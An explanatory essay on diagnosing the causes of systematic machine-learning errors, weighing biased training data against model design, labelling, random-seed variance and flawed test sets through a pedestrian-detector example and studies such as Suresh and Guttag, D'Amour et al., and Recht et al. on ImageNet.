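# Finding the causes of machine learning errors: biased training data, rival explanations and the choice of safety measures

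## What it means for training data to cause an error

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples. To build one that recognises faces or scores loan applications, developers collect cases with known answers rather than writing the rule themselves. A training procedure then searches for a rule that reproduces those answers, which they hope will also get new cases right. Such models make scattered mistakes, as does any program that handles messy inputs. They also make systematic mistakes, which are concentrated on particular people, places or conditions. For example, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) discusses commercial face-analysis programs that performed drastically worse on images of dark-skinned women.

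When a model's errors follow a pattern, people usually suspect the training data, often rightly. But the model's design, the training procedure, the labels and the circumstances of use can produce the same pattern, and a fix for one cause may not address another. So it matters exactly what people mean when they say the data caused an error.

### How a model is trained

In an invented example, developers are building a program that finds pedestrians in images from a car's camera. They gather street images and pay annotators to draw a box round every pedestrian. The boxes are the labels, that is, the right answers. The developers then split the labelled images into three sets. In Suresh and Guttag's illustration of such a split, 600 of 1,000 examples are used for training, 100 are used to compare candidate models, and 300 are held back for a final test.

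Next the developers choose a type of model, here a neural network, which is a very large formula with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. They also choose an objective, a score for how far the network's boxes lie from the annotators' boxes. Training starts from random weights. It runs a batch of images through the network, computes the score, shifts each weight a little in the direction that would have improved the score, and repeats this many thousands of times. Then the developers run the final test, decide how confident the network must be before the car treats a box as a person, and install the result.

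Suppose the test shows that this detector misses 12% of pedestrians in night images and 4% in day images, and that the training set holds far fewer night images than day images. These facts alone don't establish that the shortage of night images causes the higher miss rate, so ordering more may not reduce it.

A programmer with an ordinary bug would trace the wrong output back through the code to the faulty line. In *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks*, Chakarov, Nori and colleagues (2016) explain why this fails for a trained model, using the example of logistic regression, which is far simpler than a neural network. The output depends on every weight, and every weight depends on the whole training set, so tracing backwards leads to all of the data.

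### From a cause to a failure

In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), Simon Burton laid out the steps between a flaw in development and an accident. He built on the dependability model of Avizienis and colleagues, in which a fault puts a system into an erroneous state, which then leads to a failure. He also drew on ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, which covers systems that perform too poorly for their situation even though nothing has broken.

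In the pedestrian detector, Burton's chain might run as follows. The developers collected few night images, which is the cause. Training on them produced a network that relies on cues visible mostly in daylight, such as the contrast between clothing and pavement. This weakness is an *insufficiency*, and it is present in the weights even when the car is never driven after dark. Then a man in a dark coat steps on to an unlit crossing, and the network draws no box round him. His coat and the darkness are the *triggering condition*, the property of the situation that turns the insufficiency into an error. The car may still stop, because a radar may detect him or a plausibility check may flag that a person detected a moment ago has vanished. Burton speaks of a failure only when the steps after the model do not compensate for its error well enough to rule out an unsafe action.

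An error in a single image need not cause a failure. Burton's criterion for such a detector is that it must find each pedestrian within a critical range reliably enough, over any run of N images, to avoid a collision. With a 12% miss rate at night, three misses in a row would happen about 0.17% of the time (0.12³) if misses were independent from one image to the next. They probably aren't, because a dark coat stays dark from frame to frame. If the network keeps missing the same people, the figure could come close to 12%. Burton makes the same point without numbers, noting that a filter can remove sporadic errors but consecutive ones are harder to catch. Judging the danger therefore requires knowing what kind of weakness causes the errors as well as how often they occur.

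The chain also shows where a remedy can act. Design-time measures remove causes before anyone uses the system, for instance by changing the training data, and operation-time measures catch or contain errors while it runs. Burton sorts safety evidence along the same lines. He offers a scheme for analysis, which he illustrates with his own pedestrian detector but does not test. He writes that researchers still have to investigate, by engineering judgement and measurement, how particular causes lead to particular insufficiencies and errors. The first link, from cause to insufficiency, is the vaguest, because he lists limitations of the training data and of the model's architecture as possible causes, and the chain does not provide a way to tell which of them is at work in a given model.

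### What "biased data" covers

From here on, *training-data bias* means a systematic difference between the training data and what the model should learn. It can lie in who or what the data include, in how people measured it, or in how they labelled it. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, 2023) describes over forty potential sources of bias and, following older work on research methods, distinguishes bias from random error. A larger sample reduces random error but not bias. If the developers send the same cars down the same routes at the same hours, ten times as many images will contain the same small share of night scenes.

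Suresh and Guttag use a story to show why the general term is not enough. A medical researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She suspects that it had too few examples, so she adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains it, and the model improves. Her colleague trains a model to rate job applicants, using human assessors' ratings as labels, and it scores women lower. He also adds many more women to the data, but nothing changes, because the assessors' ratings were skewed and the new examples had the same skew.

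The story is made up, so it can't show how often either case occurs, but it does show that two people can correctly say "the data are biased" about problems that need different repairs. An earlier version of the paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), complains that "biased data" covers too many problems to help anyone develop a solution. The later version adds that the phrase treats data as a fixed object, separate from the process that produced it, and that the data are not to blame for everything. It distinguishes seven sources of harm.

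| Source | How it arises | Example from Suresh and Guttag |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data match the world, and the world as it is or was leads to a harmful model | Word embeddings (numerical representations of words, learned from large bodies of text) tie "nurse" to women and "engineer" to men |
| Representation bias | The sample holds too little of some part of the population on which people will use the model | About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, come from the United States and 2.1% from India; a classifier trained on it does worse on bridegrooms from India or Pakistan |
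| Measurement bias | A feature or label is a poor stand-in for the real quantity, or its accuracy differs between groups | Scores for defendants use arrests as a stand-in for crime, although police watch minority communities more closely |
| Aggregation bias | One model covers groups for whom the same input means different things | General language tools misread tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago, where words that look aggressive may be a local rapper's lyrics |
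| Learning bias | A modelling choice widens gaps in performance | Training that protects the privacy of individual records weakens the influence of under-represented groups and worsens performance on them |
| Evaluation bias | The test data or the metric do not match the population in use | Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of two common face benchmarks, so tests on them did not expose poor performance on this group |
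| Deployment bias | People use the model for something other than its intended problem | Courts use scores meant to predict reoffending to help set the length of sentences |

Only historical, representation and measurement bias are problems with the training data. Aggregation and learning bias come from the model and how developers fit it. Evaluation bias is different because a bad test leaves errors undetected rather than directly causing them, though over time it leads developers to favor models that have them. Suresh and Guttag say that the categories overlap, and they chose not to include a checklist of remedies because readers might think it was complete.

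Suresh and Guttag work out what people assume when they choose a remedy. Collecting more data changes the sampling, so it can help with representation bias. It probably won't help with historical or measurement bias, because the new examples come from the same world and are measured the same way. Anyone who only adds data is assuming, usually without saying so, that the labels are sound. Even a sample that matches the population perfectly can include too few members of a small group. Suresh and Guttag give the example of pregnant people, who might make up 5% of the adults in a medical dataset, leaving the model with little data about them.

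Several different causes could produce the detector's figures of 12% and 4%. The training set might have too few night images, or it might have plenty but the annotators overlooked people in the dark ones. The objective might average over all images and so reward progress on the daytime majority. Or the camera might record too little light for any model to do better. More night images would address the shortage, but they might not help with the labelling errors and could not make up for the camera's limits.

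### Cause as the result of an intervention

To say whether the shortage of night images caused the misses, we need a distinction that statisticians who study causation start with, between observing a value and setting it. *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* gives the example of stained fingers, which help to predict lung cancer because they suggest that a person smokes. Scrubbing off the stains does not change the risk. In the notation of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of this theory, P(cancer | stained) is the probability of cancer among people who happen to have stained fingers. P(cancer | do(stained)) is the probability if somebody stained people's fingers on purpose, and only this kind of quantity bears on cause.

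An *intervention* in this sense is a deliberate change to one factor, with the others held fixed, made to see what follows. Let D be the training set that the developers used and D′ an altered one. The effect of having trained on D is then

P(miss | do(data = D)) − P(miss | do(data = D′)).

The architecture, objective, training procedure and test images stay the same on both sides. Because training starts from random weights, each term should be an average over many training runs.

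This is an ordinary average causal effect. *The impact of teenage pregnancy on school dropout in Brazil* uses the same form, a difference between two do-probabilities, for a question that nobody could test by experiment. It therefore has to assume a diagram of what influences what and calculate the effect from survey-style data. Machine learning engineers, by contrast, can run the experiment by setting the training data as they like and training again, if they have the resources.

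Suppose they do, with a D′ in which half of the images show night scenes, and the night miss rate is 5%. The effect of D compared with D′ is then 12 − 5 = 7 percentage points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) describes a view that causal claims always have the form "c rather than c\* caused e rather than e\*". Philosophers contest this view, but it fits training data well. If the developers make D′ by adding night images to D, they change the size of the set as well as its composition. If they replace day images with night images, the size stays the same, but daytime performance may suffer. If they keep every image and have the annotators redraw the boxes, they are testing the labels. Each version of D′ measures a different effect, so the claim that the data caused the errors is incomplete unless it specifies which D′ is meant.

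The error rates of 12% at night and 4% by day come from one model trained on one dataset, so the gap between them does not measure this effect. It compares two triggering conditions. If the day and night pedestrians were otherwise alike, the gap would support a claim about darkness, but not one about the training set. To learn about the training set from error rates, one needs the rate under a second training set.

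### One missed pedestrian and a rate of misses

The effect described so far is on a rate, but after an accident people ask about one case, the man in the dark coat. Philosophers distinguish type causation, which concerns general patterns ("drowsy driving causes crashes"), from token causation, which concerns particular events ("the drought caused the famine"). A true claim about type causation does not settle a claim about token causation. D may account for seven points of the night miss rate even if the system would have missed this particular man anyway.

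*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) uses two quantities that make the question about the man the detector missed precise. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the error would not have happened without the cause, given that both occurred. Here, it is the chance that the model trained on D′ would have found the man, given that the model trained on D missed him. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that training on D would have produced a miss for a pedestrian whom the model trained on D′ finds.

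Error rates alone cannot determine either number. Of 1,000 night pedestrians, the D model misses 120 and the D′ model misses 50. If those 50 are all among the original 120, then 70 of the 120 misses, or 58%, depended on D. If the 50 are all different people, then all 120 misses depended on D. The rates are 12% and 5% in both cases, so the probability of necessity lies between 58% and 100%. Tian and Pearl prove that when nothing confounds the comparison, the probability of necessity is at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the ratio of the two rates, here 12/5 = 2.4. They point out that courts have often treated a ratio above 2 as the threshold for legal responsibility, which amounts to "more probable than not" on a conservative reading. The lower bound is the exact value only if the D model never detects a pedestrian whom the D′ model would miss.

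By the same count, the probability of sufficiency is between 70 and 120 out of the 950 pedestrians whom the D′ model finds, or roughly 7% to 13%. So in this example, training on D was necessary for most of the misses but rarely enough to cause one by itself. A miss also required darkness, distance, a dark coat, or some combination of these.

Theorists have continued to tighten such bounds by adding assumptions about the causal structure, most recently in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026). In machine learning, an engineer can also run both models on the same 1,000 images and count the misses they share, whereas a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it on the same day. This comparison narrows the range considerably for one pair of models, but it doesn't settle the question, because retraining from different random weights will change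 which pedestrians the network misses.

Asking whether an error would have vanished without a given cause can mislead when several causes act together. Chakarov and colleagues describe a developer whose classifier takes a car for an animal because a faulty script labelled all five cars in her training set as animals. If she corrects any one of the labels and retrains, the error stays, so by this test none of the five wrong labels caused it. The paper compares this to an election won by 56 votes to 45, in which no single vote decided the result. It instead scores each label by its probability of sufficiency, which is how often that label would decide the outcome across many hypothetical versions of the training set in which other labels are changed too. Chakarov and colleagues tested this method on film reviews after systematically corrupting 10% of the labels. Of the labels their tool picked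 out, 58% were corrupted for a logistic regression and all were corrupted for a model made of decision trees, compared with an expected 10% if labels were picked at random.

Even with perfect data, the cause we assign to a single error depends on what we choose to treat as background. *Causes and Explanations* shows that C can count as a cause of E in one causal model but not in a slightly different one. It defends this as a merit, because people can then debate which model better represents the situation. An engineer who takes the camera as given will blame the training set for the missed man, while a colleague who takes the training set as given may blame the camera with equal justification.

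Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, distinguishes two tasks that people conflate in this sort of dispute. Judging the causes of effects means looking back from an outcome to what produced it, as a court does when it assigns blame, and Dawid thinks this requires reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. Assessing the effects of causes means predicting what an intervention will do. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) cites John Stuart Mill's remark in 1843 that the effects of causes are much easier to study than the causes of effects.

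Whoever has to repair the detector mostly needs to know which cause would have to change for the errors to fall, and by how much they would fall. This is easier to establish than which cause was the developers' mistake. The best repair may even leave that mistake uncorrected. For example, an infrared camera could reduce the misses at night, although nobody would say the developers' mistake was leaving out the camera rather than collecting too little night data.

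## Why causes are hard to observe and separate

Developers repairing the night-time detector are likely to begin with the data. Law, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Tools for Semi-Automated Detection of Machine Learning Biases*, interviewed 11 people who train models at one large technology company. Nine wanted a tool to find the causes of a model's biases in its training data, and six said knowing those causes would help to remove the biases. One said that when a model of his is strongly biased, he starts by assuming the data are responsible, and another made a similar remark. We can't tell from two remarks at one company how common this habit is, or from interviews whether the suspicion is usually right.

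### The missing comparison

In June 2020 two researchers argued publicly about biased training data and an error by PULSE, a Duke University system that turns pixelated pictures of faces into sharp ones. Given a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, PULSE had produced a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote on Twitter that PULSE made everyone look white because it relied on a network trained mainly on photographs of white people. He added that if the exact same system were trained on pictures from Senegal, everyone would look African. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, answered that one cannot reduce the harms of machine learning to biased datasets. LeCun replied that he had been talking about this one system, and he agreed that bias can have other sources.

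The way PULSE works supports LeCun's claim. A pixelated picture doesn't contain enough information to recover the original face, so PULSE searches the faces that another network, the generator, can produce for one that would give the same pixelated picture. Very many faces would, so the result depends heavily on which faces the generator produces most readily, and it learned those from its training photographs. LeCun also framed his claim correctly, as a comparison between two training sets with everything else fixed.

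The best argument for Gebru's position is that this comparison changes only the training photographs. LeCun predicts that the retrained system would still turn everyone into a member of the majority group in its new training data. The photographs determine who suffers the error, but the method makes the system return a single face, with no sign of uncertainty, when thousands would fit. People also chose the photographs and decided what the system was for and how much to test it on dark-skinned faces before releasing it. A new dataset would not change those decisions.

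LeCun was predicting the result of an experiment rather than reporting one. We can observe what happened to a case under the treatment it received, but not what would have happened under another. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Developers have one set of weights, produced from one training set. In principle they can train again on different data, but a large model may cost too much to train twice, and outsiders seldom have the original data or code. Sometimes nobody has collected the alternative data. Testing a smaller version is cheaper, but requires assuming that the large model would have reacted in the same way. Even a full-size second run produces a model with different weights, so it is good evidence about the training procedure but only indirect evidence about the particular model that made the errors.

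### Datasets that differ in several ways at once

Without a retrained model, people compare existing models. Suppose the first detector misses 12% of pedestrians at night and a rival firm's misses 5%. The rival's training set has far more night images, and its annotators checked every dark image twice. The 7-point difference combines the effect of the extra images, the effect of the double-checking and any effect they have only in combination. The comparison measures only the total, so people can't tell from it how much each contributed.

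Data from ten more firms wouldn't help if the firms that collect night images are always the ones that double-check labels. This could easily be so, since both cost money. The firm's budget is then a *confounder*, a factor that influences both the suspected cause (few night images) and the error, so that the two occur together even if neither causes the other. A large budget also buys better cameras and longer training. Statisticians deal with this confounder by comparing firms with equal budgets. To do so, they need data on the budgets, and some firms with equal budgets must have made different choices about night images. Other differences between the firms can still affect the result if nobody recorded them.

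Confounding also occurs within a single dataset. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on the ink doctors draw round lesions they judge cancerous. The ink is associated with cancer because the doctors' judgement tends to be right. Suppose the program misses cancers in unmarked lesions. The missing ink may be responsible, but unmarked lesions probably also look less alarming, and the existing pictures can't separate the two explanations. To separate them, someone would have to test the program on the same picture with and without ink.

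Sometimes errors help produce the data that people blame for them. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski describe a loop, taken from an earlier survey, in which biased data shape an algorithm, its results shape what users do, and the users produce the next round of data. If test drivers learn to avoid the unlit streets where the detector does badly, the next recordings will contain fewer of them. The detector's errors will then have partly caused the shortage of night images that is supposed to explain them.

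A retraining experiment can isolate the cause of an error only if the developers change one thing at a time. Night images, for example, may also show emptier streets and different neighbourhoods. Adding them can therefore change the number of pedestrians per image as well as the lighting, unless the developers choose new images that match the old ones in every other respect they can think of.

### Causes that depend on each other

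Suppose the developers run clean experiments, averaged over enough training runs to remove the effect of chance. They test two changes to the detector, more night images and a different network architecture, separately and together. These are the miss rates at night.

| | Old architecture | New architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 12% | 10% |
| More night images | 9% | 4% |

Together the changes remove 8 percentage points, but the share attributed to the data depends on which change is made first. If the developers add the images first, the rate falls from 12% to 9%, so the data account for 3 points and the architecture for the other 5. If they change the architecture first, the rate falls from 12% to 10%, and adding the images then lowers it to 4%, so the data account for 6 points and the architecture for 2. Both calculations are correct and use the same four measurements.

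The answers differ because of an *interaction*, where the effect of one cause depends on whether another is present. Separately, the changes are worth 3 and 2 points, or 5 in total, and the remaining 3 points appear only when the developers make both. Perhaps the old network shrinks every image until a distant figure in a dark coat disappears, so it learns little from more examples of such figures. The new network keeps the detail but needs examples to learn what it means.

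People who want a single number for each cause often use a rule from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing a group's winnings by averaging what each member adds, over every order in which the members could join. Here the data get (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5 points and the architecture gets (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5, which sum to 8. This splits the 3-point interaction equally between them. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions, including that the shares add up to the total and that a member who never adds anything gets nothing.

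Those are sensible conditions for dividing money, but no change the developers can make to this detector lowers its miss rate by 4.5 points. More night images lower it by 3 points with the old network and by 6 with the new one, so anyone deciding whether to pay for the images needs to know which network the car will use. The 4.5 is a conventional summary of the four measurements and adds no new information about the detector.

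Whether two causes interact can depend on the scale used to measure their effects. The extra images alone leave 75% of the original misses, and the new architecture alone leaves about 83%. If the two together had left 62.5% of the misses, a miss rate of 7.5%, their effects would have been independent when measured as proportions, but the combined gain would have been 4.5 percentage points, slightly less than the 5 expected from adding the separate gains. The actual rate with both changes is 4%, so they reinforce each other on either scale. The number of training conditions needed to cover every combination also grows quickly, from four for two suspected causes to 1,024 for ten.

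In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, used interactions of this kind to argue that choices in a model's design can amplify or curb the harm that a given dataset does. One of her examples is compression, in which developers remove most of a network's weights to make it small and fast. Overall accuracy hardly changes, but the new errors fall disproportionately on kinds of input that are rare in the data. Training length may matter in a similar way, because networks tend to learn rare patterns late. Hooker also argued that developers will always be training on imperfect data, because nobody can balance a dataset on every attribute that might matter, and often nobody has recorded the attributes. She concluded that they should look for designs that tolerate such data.

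Someone who puts the data first can fairly reply that compression hurts the rare examples because they are rare, and that balanced data would leave no rare group to hurt. This doesn't refute Hooker. Her compression example compares two cells in a row of the table, where the images are fixed, so it shows an effect of the design. LeCun's thought experiment about Senegal compares two cells in a column, where the architecture is fixed, so it shows an effect of the data. Both effects can be large at once, and experiments on face recognition have since varied the data and the design. I give more weight to Hooker's practical argument than to any claim about which cause is the "real" one, because the easier repair may be to either the data or the design.

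### Causes that stand in for each other

Redundant causes are an extreme case of interaction. Suppose the annotators overlooked people in dark coats, and the software that prepares the images also deepens the shadows until those people are no longer visible. When the developers correct only the labels, the miss rate stays at 12%, because the people still don't show up in the images. When they restore the original labels and correct the shadows instead, it stays at 12%, because the labels still train the network to ignore those people. The rate falls, say to 5%, only when they correct both, so a team that tested each suspected cause separately would wrongly rule out both.

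Training data often contain many near-copies of the same thing. Changing one copy makes little difference while the others remain, as with the five mislabelled cars that Chakarov and colleagues describe. Estimates of what single examples contribute can therefore miss the effect of the group. Shortcuts, the cues that predict the right answer in the training data but not in general, can also substitute for each other. If the pictures of suspicious skin lesions had contained rulers as well as ink, a program retrained on pictures without ink could have relied on the rulers.

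When removing a factor changes nothing, developers learn only that the factor makes no difference while everything else stays the same. Two effects may also have cancelled out. For example, new night images might lower the miss rate by 3 points while the hasty labels on them raise it by 3. Removing factors in combination would help, but 20 factors form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and each combination needs its own training runs.

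### Differences between identical training runs

*Seed variance* is the difference in behaviour between models that differ only in their seed, the number from which the computer derives the random starting weights and usually the order of the training examples. To measure it, D'Amour and colleagues trained a common image classifier, ResNet-50, 50 times on ImageNet with different seeds. The 50 models performed almost identically on the standard test, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the standard test did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated pictures.

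D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline *underspecified* when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They compare this to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions. Many rules can classify the clean ImageNet photographs equally well, but some happen to work better than others on pixelated images. The standard test can't distinguish between these rules, so the random seed in effect determines which one the model learns.

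The ink on the skin lesions was a different kind of case, because the best possible score on the training data required using the ink, so every well-trained model should pick up the same fault. D'Amour and colleagues call that a structural failure. Retraining with new seeds helps to distinguish it from underspecification. An error that persists across seeds points towards the data or the design, while one that appears with only some seeds suggests underspecification. The data are partly responsible in the second case too, since examples that penalised the bad rules might have excluded them. But it would be wrong to say that the data made the model adopt a bad rule, when the same data also produced models without it.

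The medical tests in the same paper gave less clear results. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a program that classifies skin conditions, varying only the random starting weights of the last training stage. The measured gap in accuracy between skin types differed from version to version. For one skin type, with 798 test images, the versions varied more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03). For another, with 437 images, chance could explain the variation (p = 0.29). D'Amour and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. The evidence was firmer for ten versions of an eye-disease program, whose performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test (p = 0.007).

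The problem persisted with more data and a larger network. Thirty runs of a bigger classifier, pretrained on a much larger image collection, averaged 86.2% on the standard test. The standard deviation across runs was 0.1 points on that test but 1.9 points on pictures with altered contrast. This network is small by current standards, and few organisations could afford to train one of today's largest models thirty times to measure the effect of the seed.

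A retraining test needs enough runs to average out the variance between seeds. If the detector's night miss rate varied between seeds as much as accuracy on pixelated pictures did, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 2.4 × √2, or 3.4 points. The 3-point gain from adding night images could then easily be luck. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 1 point would take about a dozen runs on each side. The interaction is harder to detect because its estimate combines all four cells of the table. With one run in each cell, the estimate would have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, while the effect itself is 3 points.

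The sample of training data is another source of luck. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) drew many random resamples of one training set and fitted a model to each. They defined *self-consistency* as the probability that two such models agree about a given person. It runs from about 0.5, where the models split evenly, to 1, where they all agree. They trained 101 random forests, a type of model, on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. About half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, so whether the model predicted that they would reoffend depended on which resample it was trained on.

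Many fairness studies measure the gap between groups on only a handful of models. Cooper and colleagues found that individual models had widely different error rates for each group, but when they averaged over many models, most of the gaps on common benchmarks nearly disappeared. With logistic regression on COMPAS, the false alarm rates for white and non-white defendants differed by 2.1 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8. A developer who tests only one model could therefore spend months looking for the cause of a gap that would disappear if the model were retrained on another sample of the data.

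One of the two exceptions was Old Adult, an older benchmark built on census records. Averaged over many models, the false negative rate there was 11.6% for men and 5.3% for women. A gap that remains after averaging is more likely to have a systematic cause. Even where the gap disappeared, the data may still be biased, because Cooper and colleagues counted errors against the recorded labels. If those labels are skewed, as when arrests stand in for crimes, models' predictions can match each other and the labels and still be wrong.

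### Errors in the measurement itself

The test used to measure an error rate can also be at fault. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the ImageNet test set as faithfully as they could. They collected 10,000 new pictures from Flickr, the photo site the original team had used, and had online workers check the labels under the original instructions. Models' accuracy was roughly 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures, with the best model falling from 82.9% to 72.2%.

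Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop in scores. Chance in drawing the pictures could account for about one point at most. Years of tuning against the old test set might have inflated the old scores, or the new pictures might differ from the old ones. They saw no way to separate these two explanations for a single model, so they compared many models. If tuning were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most, but each point gained on the old test went with a gain of 1.1 points on the new one. This counts against the usual form of overfitting to a test set, although it can't rule out a loss that affects all models equally.

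They concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. They measured difficulty by selection frequency, the share of workers who agree that a picture shows what its label says. They built three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled pictures. Average accuracy changed by −11.8, −3.2 or +2.1 points compared with the original test, depending on how strictly they selected the pictures. That 14-point range was about as wide as the range between all the neural networks they tested, excluding the oldest designs. The 11.8-point drop was puzzling because they had matched that set to the original on selection frequency, so it shouldn't have been harder.

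In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in the matching. Recht and colleagues had estimated each picture's selection frequency from only about ten workers, so the estimates were quite noisy. Engstrom and colleagues use coins to explain the consequence. If you flip many fair coins ten times each and keep those that land heads every time, their record matches that of coins that always land heads, but on the next ten flips they will land heads only about half the time. The pool of candidate pictures from Flickr probably contained more doubtful pictures than ImageNet, whose makers had already filtered theirs, so high scores were more often due to luck in the pool than in ImageNet.

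When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each picture, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. Recht and colleagues had measured 71% for the original pictures and 73% for the new ones. After correcting for this difference between the two sets, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop (± 1.0) remained unexplained. The estimate depends on the correction method, and two simpler methods left 5.7 and 4.6 points. Still, the explanation passed a good test on the original data. Using five workers per picture instead of ten, which adds noise, widened the drop from 12 to 14 points.

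Recht and colleagues were right that the new pictures were harder for the models, but most of the extra difficulty came from an accident in building the test. Someone who searched the training data to explain why classifiers lose 12 points on supposedly the same kind of picture would have missed the main cause.

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) offer a further explanation in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*. Many pictures show several things, but the standard score counts only one label as correct. By their count, about 48% of the new pictures have more than one valid label, against 16% of the old ones. The 315 models they tested dropped by roughly 6 to 14 points on the standard score. When they accepted any valid label, the drops ranged from 0 to 11 points and were below 1 point for 78 models.

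Their explanation has its own measurement problem, because the extra labels for the two sets came from different annotation projects. An earlier check of 1,000 pictures from each set had found multiple labels in 34.4% of the new pictures and 30.0% of the old, a far smaller difference. If the new set's annotators were just more willing to add labels, accepting all their labels would shrink the gap artificially. The explanation may also overlap with that of Engstrom and colleagues, since workers may be less inclined to confirm a label when the picture shows several objects, so the points that each explanation accounts for can't simply be added up.

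Measuring a gap between groups also requires knowing who belongs to which group. Five of the 11 practitioners whom Law and colleagues interviewed had trouble getting this information. One had tried demographic data from two suppliers and found in spot checks that much of it was wrong.

The pedestrian detector's 12% miss rate is uncertain for similar reasons. A miss counts only if an annotator drew a box round the pedestrian in the test image. If the annotators overlooked the darkest figures, the 12% leaves out the detector's failures on those people, and the true miss rate is probably higher. If the annotators then recheck the test images more carefully while the developers retrain the detector on better labels, the new detector may find more people than the old one and still have a higher measured miss rate, because the test now counts pedestrians who were previously unlabelled.

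## Dividing an error gap into parts with different remedies

Retraining a model on altered data can be expensive, so developers first want to narrow down the suspected causes. Several statistical methods help them do this by dividing a difference in error rates into parts, each of which suggests a different kind of repair. These methods mostly use data and models the developers already have.

### Noise, bias and variance

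In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) divide the error gap between two groups of people into differences in noise, bias and variance. They imagine training the same type of model many times, each on a fresh random sample of data. For each case, the *main prediction* is the majority vote of these models, and the *optimal prediction* is the best possible guess from the recorded features. *Noise* is how often the actual outcome differs from the optimal prediction. *Bias* is how often the main prediction differs from the optimal one. *Variance* is how often a single model's prediction differs from the main prediction.

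In the pedestrian detector, a man whom the camera records as solid black adds to the noise, because no model could find him in the image. If the network shrinks every image until distant figures vanish, almost every version of it will miss them, and this error is bias. Variance is the disagreement about a figure among versions trained on different samples of images.

Each group's error rate is the sum of its three terms, so the gap between groups A and B is

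gap = |(N_A − N_B) + (B_A − B_B) + (V_A − V_B)|.

For yes-or-no predictions, the noise and variance terms are weighted. Where the majority vote is wrong, any model that disagrees with it is right, so variance there lowers the error and has a negative weight.

Suppose a model errs on 10% of cases in group A and 18% in group B, divided as follows (in percentage points).

| | Group A | Group B | Difference | Remedy |
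|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 6 | 7 | 1 | Record more informative features |
| Bias | 3 | 4 | 1 | Use a different type of model |
| Variance | 1 | 7 | 6 | Collect more training examples |
| Total | 10 | 18 | 8 | |

Variance accounts for 6 of the gap's 8 points, so more data should help narrow it, especially data from group B. If unlimited data removed all the variance, the error rates would fall to 9% and 11%. Better features would do little to narrow the gap, because noise differs by only 1 point between the groups. But noise is the largest part of group A's error and ties for the largest part of group B's, so developers who also want fewer errors overall might still start with the features.

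Variance is the easiest term to estimate. Developers train many models on resampled data and count how often each one departs from the majority. To predict what more data would do, Chen and colleagues use learning curves. They train on larger and larger parts of the data, record each group's error, and fit the curve

error(n) = αn^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of training examples. The first part shrinks as n grows, and δ is the level at which the curve flattens out. δ contains both the noise and any bias that would remain with unlimited data, and it is much harder to separate those two. No method for estimating noise comes with a guarantee unless one makes assumptions about the data.

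Chen and colleagues tried this on census records of 32,561 people, with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 38.8% of high-earning men and 44.8% of high-earning women. (Cooper and colleagues report a higher rate for men on this dataset, apparently because they divided by all men and all women, not just high earners.) It also wrongly predicted high earnings for 11.1% of lower-earning men and 3.3% of lower-earning women. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people shrank the gap in missed high earners by 40%. The fitted curves suggest that unlimited data would still leave gaps of about 4 points in missed high earners and 8 points in wrong predictions of high earnings, so more data would narrow the first gap but not the second.

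The evidence about noise was less consistent. One estimation method gave 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, which would explain much of the men's higher overall error. Another gave no more than 4.0% for men and 2.7% for women. The two ranges for men don't overlap, so at least one is wrong.

Where noise seems to be the problem, Chen and colleagues look for clusters of people in which the gap is especially wide, to learn which features are missing. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, the figures were 54.3% and 46.1%. They suggest that the recorded features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that finer job categories could help, but they didn't test this. They also applied the approach to a model that predicts deaths in intensive care from doctors' and nurses' notes.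 For cancer patients, its error rate ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. Learning curves suggested that more notes would not help, so they recommended adding laboratory results and fuller patient histories.

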